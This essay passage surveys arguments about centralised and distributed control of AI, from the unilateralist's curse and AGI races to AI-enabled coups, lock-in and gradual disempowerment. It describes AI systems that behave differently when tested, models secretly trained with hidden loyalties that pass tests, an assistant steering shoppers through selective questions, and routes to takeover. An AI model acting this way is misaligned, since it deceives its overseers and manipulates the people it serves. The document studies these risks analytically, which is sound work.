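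Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, but the person with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the step is taken. Adding people who can act alone therefore makes a harmful step more likely, whereas adding voters usually makes a majority decision more reliable. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who expected little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

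The formula assumes that the exporters make mistakes independently. If all ten followed one AI adviser with the same data, the chance of any ban would fall back to 5%, but all ten would then impose it at the same time.

### Remedies that need no central authority

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow this principle.

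- The actors share their data and reasoning first. This may not end the disagreement, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous step.
- Each actor demands a higher estimated benefit before acting, because being the only one in favour is a sign of having overestimated.
- Each actor keeps a private opinion but defers to the group on what to do, for example by obeying a law or a vote. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse.

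The table compares some of these rules for four actors. In it, the step's true value is either −1 or +1, and each actor's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher bar is an estimate of 1. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that this bar is best for four actors if the true values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Chance of taking the harmful step | Chance of taking the beneficial step |
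|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on a positive estimate | 50% | 99.9% |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| At least three of the four must agree | 1.4% | 88% |

A single decider does worse than the vote in both columns, because the decision rests on one estimate instead of four. It also does worse than the higher bar. Central authority would be the best remedy here only if it had some further advantage, such as better judgement or access to everyone's estimates.

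The most plausible advantage of a single centre is enforcement. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Four agree to obey a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, and advice to defer to the others will not stop it.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a good step. If ten governments must all ratify a useful treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 40% of the time. The UN Security Council works this way, since each of its five permanent members has a veto.

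A common objection is that lone actors have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds a reply on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues also argue that people remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that past societies may have suppressed dissent so heavily that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. The historical record is also a poor guide to irreversible steps, because nobody would be left to count a step that destroyed their civilisation.

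### How rivalry cuts spending on safety

Rivals can take dangerous steps even when they judge the danger correctly. Suppose two developers each need a year to build a powerful AI system and should then test it for six months. If the first to finish takes most of the reward, a developer that skips the tests beats one that doesn't. Both may therefore skip the tests, although each would prefer that both ran them.

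Governments worry about a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of thinking. Some people expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. The table shows the payoffs to one country as supporters of racing see them, then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do.

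| The country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

Supporters assign payoffs that make racing the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for both sides racing, because of the added danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage may be hard to get. Such an advantage may require a lead of many generations of AI, and a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

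They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense, since on their own numbers racing is never worse than holding back and is still better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Let r be the chance that the rival races if the country does, and h the chance if the country holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2r on average and holding back 3 − 3h, so restraint pays if

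h < (2/3)r

To be the better choice, restraint has to cut the chance that a rival will race by more than a third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact fraction means little, but the disagreement depends on how much restraint influences the rival. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

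Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a dangerous ability does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) connects racing to the unilateralist's curse. Even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

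### The singleton and the vulnerable world

A world with one decision-maker at the top would have neither problem. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order whose single highest agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton might enforce only a few background rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and leave people free to pursue quite different aims. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually.

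A singleton's main benefit is that it can end arms races and solve other global coordination problems. The main risk, in Bostrom's words, is that "All the eggs are in one basket." Today, if a country adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

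By the formula for the curse, replacing ten actors with one cuts the chance of a harmful step from 40% to 5% only if the new body is as careful as each of the ten was. If it silences its critics and its chance of error rises above 40%, the merger has made the world less safe. Even if the chance stays at 5% per decision, the merger mostly delays harm rather than preventing it. After 14 such decisions, the single body is more likely than not to have taken at least one harmful step, while ten separate actors would reach that point after two.

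*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) begins its case for stronger control by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any angry student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have undone the discovery.

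The hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes.
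- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are involved.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The remedies for the unilateralist's curse do not work on that last group, because its members would not obey a vote. Bostrom finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that persuading half of them to change would cut the risk by only 5–10%, because very few people would need to use a sufficiently destructive technology to cause a disaster.

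He concludes that a general defence needs extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. One version is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers investigate what it flags. At $140 per person per year, covering 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sets aside almost all the dangers of such policing, which he considers well known. The argument therefore gives a reason for more central control without weighing the reasons against it. One of those reasons is that a surveillance system on this scale would itself threaten civilisation if the wrong people ran it.

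### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes using an AI as a guardian. He argues that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with technology, and that governments are too slow to keep watch. The safest solution would be a superintelligence that reliably shared human values, but nobody knows how to build one. Goertzel therefore suggests a more limited AI to keep order while people work on that problem.

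The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

- preventing technologies that threaten its mission
- helping to end disease and scarcity
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- leaving its own goals alone and not rapidly raising its own intelligence
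- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel's later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a guardian that would hold back superhuman AI forever.

This is close to a world brain with military force. Goertzel accepts that installing it would take either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party acting without asking the others. The second route would itself be the most dangerous kind of unilateral action, because the party most optimistic about the design would be the one to switch it on.

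Critics also doubt that a Nanny AI would be easier to make safe than a fully friendly AI. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that it would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel replies that an AI has no natural greed, so it would have no reason to abandon the goals its designers gave it. But the designers might fail to give it the goals they intended. Goertzel proposes instructing the Nanny to stay open to the suggestion that it has misinterpreted its instructions, but admits that it could also misinterpret this instruction.

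He also wants people to become familiar with the system before giving it too much power. That familiarity has become harder to rely on. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading AI systems can now often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

### One developer, one regulator or one decision system

The arguments so far support different kinds of centre, and people often use an argument for one kind to defend another.

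| What there is only one of | Its job | The problem it could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the most capable AI | Races between the developers it replaces |
| Regulator | Limits what others may build or do | Lone actors, and rivals who skip safety tests |
| Decision system | Recommends or makes decisions, such as grain releases | Decisions that depend on one another |

Development, regulation and decision-making can each be centralised separately. One developer could sell its model to 100 grain agencies that each make their own decisions. One regulator could supervise ten competing developers. A single grain system could run on software from whichever company offered the best price that year.

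The unilateralist's curse is at most a reason to create a body that can forbid harmful steps. A rule against sudden export bans would prevent the panic in the example and still let the agencies set their own weekly releases. A race between AI companies is a reason to restrain or merge the companies, but it is irrelevant to whether one system should allocate the world's grain. Goertzel's Nanny combines a regulator with a decision system, so justifying it requires arguments for both.

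### Whether the West should have one AGI project

The most detailed debate is about whether there should be a single developer. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one such project with several.

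Merging Western AI developers into one project would reduce racing among them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Customers may also choose the safer product if they can tell which one it is.

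The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But a single large project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China could also find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

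Centralisation could also make it harder or easier to steal a model by copying its trained parameters. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail and could use the government's best protection. But it is also a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and with more resources. Some weak points, such as the number of staff and buildings, grow with the total size of the development effort, however many projects it is split into. Forethought expects centralisation to do more to keep models away from terrorists than from China, which has both the means and the motive to keep trying.

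The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct, less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and closer ties to the government. Forethought's tentative conclusion is that centralising is "probably net bad" for this reason, which depends on how control of AI turns into political power. It names several findings that would change its view:

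- Only a single project could be made secure enough.
- Regulation could not restrain racing among Western companies.
- China could not speed up in response.
- Someone designed checks that a very powerful project could not simply ignore.
- The danger of AI escaping human control or spreading to terrorists outweighed the danger from concentrated power.

The note doesn't estimate the size of most of these effects, so its verdict rests on judgement. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and a reader who thinks it is much higher could weigh the risks differently. Forethought is more confident that a good version of either arrangement is much better than a bad version of the same arrangement. Both good versions need a competent US government, either to run one project or to regulate several.

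Some people argue that a merger is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought answers that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also limit a leader's advantage, for instance by requiring it to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

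### An international project

Several countries could share a single project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a later note, sketches one modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and others, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train any AI with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without the project's approval, and the project could change that limit as training methods improved.

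The US would hold 52% of the votes, the other founders 15% between them, and later members and countries in good standing the rest. The US could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the US could not make them alone. The US and the other founders would together hold 67%, just enough to pass a major decision by themselves, and no major decision could pass without the US. The note acknowledges that the plan gives most of the world's people very little say.

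The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. This would protect them against a takeover by one member, but it would also create a form of the unilateralist's curse, because any one leader could wrongly block the project. If each founder had a 5% chance of wrongly using the switch in a crisis, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 37%. The switches may still be worth having, because a needless shutdown is probably much less harmful than being unable to order a necessary one.

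The note tentatively prefers this plan to a US government project, regulated private development or a project led by the United Nations. Its author has since become more hesitant, and now gives more weight to two possibilities that would each weaken the case for a monopoly: AI may speed up its own development less dramatically than once seemed likely, and ordinary commercial pressure may be enough to make AI safe.

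### Slowing a race without a merger

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four paths for AI governance. The institute expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default. Barnett and Scher favour an "Off Switch", the shared legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, followed at some point by a halt. The table gives their ratings of the risks.

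| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the first row assumes that countries manage to build the Off Switch, which they admit is difficult. Still, Barnett and Scher disagree sharply with Forethought about how dangerous AI is, yet both oppose a single national project. Barnett and Scher's preferred path centralises the power to halt AI development and leaves open how many developers there are.

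Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer agreements, with ways to check compliance and penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating. They are less sure about deterrence through sabotage, in which each country threatens to disable any rival project that gets too far ahead. This might buy time, but if data centres became too secure to hack, countries could only threaten missile strikes, and one might strike a suspected project that did not exist.

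An agreement is easier to reach if the race has not properly begun. Rendall and colleagues found little sign in October 2026 that China was trying to beat the US to superintelligence. They also noted that Washington had loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange in an all-out race. This evidence concerns the public behaviour of governments, so it cannot rule out a secret programme and is weak evidence about competition between companies. American politics is a serious obstacle to an agreement. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a September 2026 news report that he had played down calls for a slowdown.

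Any limit on computing power will also weaken over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer and more ordinary chips, which are harder to monitor. An international monopoly has this problem as much as a treaty between separate developers does, because it too has to detect and stop anyone training a powerful model outside it. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety could succeed even if countries agree on nothing else. Such research requires no merger and no limit on anyone's computing, and it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

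## How control of a decision system becomes power over people

Forethought objected to a single AGI project mainly because it would give too much power to whoever ran it. A decision system that many people depend on can pose the same danger, even if its designers never meant it for governing. Its owner can refuse to serve people, choose which options they see, watch them, or use the system to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

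### Withdrawing the service

A supplier has power over any customer who would lose a lot without the service. Suppose the owner of the central grain system threatens to cut off one country unless it changes its vote on a treaty. Without the system's advice, the country's agency would waste $10 million worth of grain a week, and it would need 30 weeks to set up a replacement. The country could lose up to $300 million, so it has a reason to accept any demand that costs it less than that. If the agency could switch in a week, the country would lose only $10 million. The owner may never have to carry out the threat, so outsiders may never hear of it.

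An accidental outage gives nobody this kind of power, because nobody chooses who loses the service or offers to restore it for a price.

Access to an AI model can be withdrawn quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals to two versions of a model it had just released. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

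| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and Anthropic switches off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

The US government's order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans lost access too, because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The National Security Agency also reportedly lost access to Mythos 5, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's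 powerful AI models*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could get round the models' safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

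Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Most of the public detail about the trigger comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for their research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of joint work would also "strengthen America's leadership in AI", which is a different aim from preventing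 cyberattacks. The government may have acted for good reasons, but the dispute left it with more influence over the company.

Suppliers can also refuse governments. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". Many people would welcome that refusal, but it meant a private company was deciding how a democratic government's armed forces could use its models.

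### Redundancy against a government order

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn from the U.S. restrictions on AI. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports that he called for "redundancy and diversity" in AI and compared the danger to the hidden links between banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

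A grain agency that subscribes to two American models can use one if a data centre failure takes down the other, but a single order from Washington could remove both. To guard against such an order, the agency needs a second system that the US government cannot switch off. It also needs to know where it depends on each model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that US controls on a model can extend to internal tools and automated agents that send requests to it.

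In Europe the withdrawal strengthened an existing campaign for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data that a country controls itself. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026) and that nobody should hold the "kill switch" to its critical infrastructure (dts Nachrichtenagentur, *EU-Kommissarin kritisiert US-KI-Exportbeschränkungen*, 2026).

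The Commission had proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and attract €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

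The Decoder reports that some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European models, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access to foreign models through contracts and trade policy. A contract is cheaper, but it may not preserve access under an export ban. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) says that on 7 July the European Commission published an action plan acknowledging that companies outside the EU develop most of the strongest models.

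Withdrawing access to an AI system tends to weaken the power that comes from controlling it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Customers can become less dependent only if they can build or buy an alternative, which would be impossible if a world brain had no competitors.

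### Choosing which options people see

An advisory system can also steer people who believe they are choosing freely. Suppose a grain official wants to release 60,000 tonnes, but the system's owner wants a high world price. The system shows three plans, for 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tonnes, with accurate forecasts for each, and the official picks 40,000. The official has received no orders and still has full legal authority, but the owner has kept 20,000 tonnes off the market by limiting the options.

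*Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* (Helbing and eight co-authors, published in German in 2015 and in English in 2017) warned of this on a much larger scale. A nudge arranges choices to make one more likely without forbidding the others, like the default pension plan in Koralus's example. The article calls nudges based on detailed personal data "big nudging". A government or company with enough data could work out which nudge would move each person, and steer a whole population towards goals that the population never discussed.

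They had two main objections to a central system. First, it might pursue the wrong goal, or improve one thing and damage another. They suggested, for example, that fitness bracelets from health insurers might reduce heart disease but lead to more hip operations. Second, whoever took over the system would also take over its influence, and criminals or extremists might do so.

The article had little direct evidence about how well AI could steer people, but recent experiments provide some. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change British adults' views on political issues in typed conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table gives the average shift compared with a conversation about something non-political.

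| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | How much further AI moved people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then had about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

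The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to roughly human speed and length. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

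When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their agreement with the policy had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a tenth of a population had one such conversation, the population's average agreement would be about 0.2 points higher months later. A single adviser that everyone consulted every day would have many more chances to persuade, but the experiment does not show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

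AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause. In both projects the researchers paid participants to take part, whereas a voter at home would not have that incentive to stay in the conversation.

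An adviser could steer people by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. The customer answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that fits those answers, though another would have suited the customer better. The test used simulated customers, so it shows that the method is possible but not how often it would work on people. The method is a commercial version of the danger Koralus saw in advisers that ask questions.

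If only one campaign can afford the most persuasive AI model, that campaign gains an advantage, but if every campaign can use it, the advantage may pass to the supplier, which decides what positions its models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones, as Hackenburg and Wagner's team points out. Competition among suppliers with different views would weaken each supplier's influence, but a customer's own AI adviser could still steer that customer.

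### Watching people

A central system has to collect information to work, and the same information shows its owner who is vulnerable. The body that runs the grain system would know which of the 100 countries was about to run out of grain. It could use this knowledge to send help, to buy up grain before the price rose, or to time a threat. If the agencies kept separate systems but sent their questions to one supplier, the supplier could learn much of this from the questions.

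Safety can be a reason to keep such records. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, and admitted that this had a real downside with customers. A supplier that deleted everything immediately would find misuse harder to detect. So the dispute is mostly about who can read the records and what else they may use them for.

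AI changes surveillance mainly by reducing the labour required. If one officer can keep track of 100 people, watching a country of 50 million takes 500,000 officers. If an AI system reads everyone's messages and flags one person in 1,000, officers need to follow up on only 50,000 people, which takes 500 officers. The other 499,500 officers could have warned a neighbour, leaked a file or refused to go on.

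### Replacing officials and soldiers

Rulers have always needed many other people to carry out their orders. Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 and failed, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each commander independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If ten copies of one AI system command the units instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse. If they do act alike, and the chance of refusal is still 20%, the chance that all ten obey rises to 80%.

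In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in this way. They describe three routes:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a company's chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person above the law or the institution. Military systems of this kind could carry out orders that soldiers would refuse.
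- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone who helps build an AI system secretly trains it to serve them. The system behaves normally in tests and may pass the loyalty on when it helps to build its successors. Governments and armies could then install it without knowing whom it serves.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. They could plan a takeover with the equivalent of a huge expert staff, none of whom would talk to a journalist.

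None of these routes requires the AI to develop its own goals. An AI that did exactly what its controllers wanted would be more useful for a coup, so research that makes AI more obedient does not remove the danger and could increase it.

The same uniformity could protect people if designers built the systems to reliably refuse illegal orders. An army of such machines might be safer than one of frightened conscripts. But anyone who could retrain the machines could remove the refusal from all of them at once, so the protection depends on who controls updates. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with coups, to have experts check for hidden loyalties, and to share access to the strongest systems among several bodies.

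Distributed control helps against a hidden loyalty only if the systems don't all run on one model. If they ran on models from several unconnected developers, a conspirator would have to corrupt most of the models or act before the others could respond.

The argument is about future AI that can do most of the work of a state and an army. AI systems in 2026 still need people to supply, repair and guard them, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a supplier can still object. Hidden loyalties may be the most urgent of the three problems, because someone could plant them years before the systems were capable enough to help in a coup.

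### From the first AGI project to a world government

Power over one country could turn into power over all of them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it. The argument has three steps:

1. The project decides what its AI should value and whom it should obey. By default, the project's governing board has the last word.
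2. The AI speeds up its own development so much that the project soon has superintelligence, while everyone else is far behind.
3. The project can then automate most of the economy, disarm its rivals and stop them from building superintelligence of their own. It may choose to share power, but nobody can make it do so.

The scenario depends on the second step. If progress slows or competitors catch up within months, the project has a valuable product but no way to rule the world. Forethought calls the scenario speculative and the note a work in progress.

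Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government can watch it and take control by force. The events of June 2026 fit that view, since one letter was enough to take the best models of Anthropic, a leading company, offline worldwide. But Anthropic was far from having superintelligence, and a company that had it might be able to resist. A government project would face no such authority at home, though foreign governments could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

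Forethought thinks the scenario, if realistic, strengthens the case for a project run jointly by several democratic governments, as in the Intelsat-style plan described earlier. Fixing each member's voting share would stop any country from gaining control by creating billions of digital citizens. The project would give countries outside it major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the model or attack the data centres.

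The note's case for leaving most countries out is weaker. Forethought reasons that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number with a say by 100 million, while then including all 8 billion adds relatively little. But the second step still gives 7.9 billion more people a say, which the ratio obscures. Forethought's better argument seems to be that a global democracy is unlikely to be feasible because the US would have to give up so much power.

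### Why such power may be hard to undo

Lock-in occurs when an arrangement becomes so hard to change that it may last indefinitely. Most concentrations of power have ended because a ruler died, supporters changed sides, a rival grew stronger or the public rebelled. AI could weaken all of these checks. Surveillance can reveal a rebellion early, steering can keep it from gaining support, and the threat of losing services can deter people from joining. Machines that have replaced officials and soldiers will not change sides unless someone reprogrammes them.

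AI might even remove the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could store a precise record of its goals, keep many copies and compare them to correct any drift. A human dynasty has no such method for keeping heirs committed to the founder's goals. They think the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if it also had no outside rivals.

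A small reduction in the yearly chance of losing power makes a large difference over time. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of falling within about 14 years. If better control cuts the yearly chance to 0.1%, that period rises to almost 700 years.

The calculation depends on the chance staying low, which nobody can know in advance. A ruler who relies on AI still has to keep it working and stop close allies from taking it over. A plan for permanent rule could also fail because the founders made a mistake in the goals they stored, though that failure might be worse for everyone than if the plan had succeeded.

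Forethought proposes making any arrangement for governing AGI explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, so that the first generation's ideas aren't fixed for all time. But a binding agreement needs someone who can enforce it, and in this scenario nobody is strong enough to do so. The expiry date would need to be built into the AI itself, for example by having the systems stop obeying the board once its term had ended.

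### Losing control with nobody in charge

Dividing decisions among many systems does not guarantee that people stay in control of them, although the dangers described so far seem to be reasons to distribute control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that competition could push people out of power without any coup, ruler or rebellious machine.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, an organisation that keeps people in them falls behind one that doesn't. As organisations come to need people less, they have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money and can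 neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

The changes can also reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their income from AI can lobby for laws that favour more use of AI, and AI-written media can make those laws seem normal.

The grain agencies could lose control in the same way. At first, officials in all 100 countries spend two days checking each release. A few agencies drop the check, sell before the others and get better prices. The rest do the same because they lose money by waiting. After some years the systems trade too fast for any official to follow, although nobody decided to hand the world's grain to machines. An agency could reinstate its officials at any time, but it alone would lose money from the delay.

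People would still have votes and property, and they could use AI advisers to warn them that their influence was shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the courts, police and elections that protect those rights might also come to run on AI. A warning also doesn't help someone who would lose out by acting alone, as with Pigou's drivers, who all knew that the narrow road was slow.

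The argument is conceptual and gives no good way to estimate how fast the process would be. Governments may also be more effective than it implies, since they have often stopped competition that harmed all the competitors, for example by limiting working hours. A mandatory two-day wait before every grain release would remove the advantage of skipping the check. But some body would need the power to enforce the wait in all 100 countries, and it could then become a danger of the kind described above.

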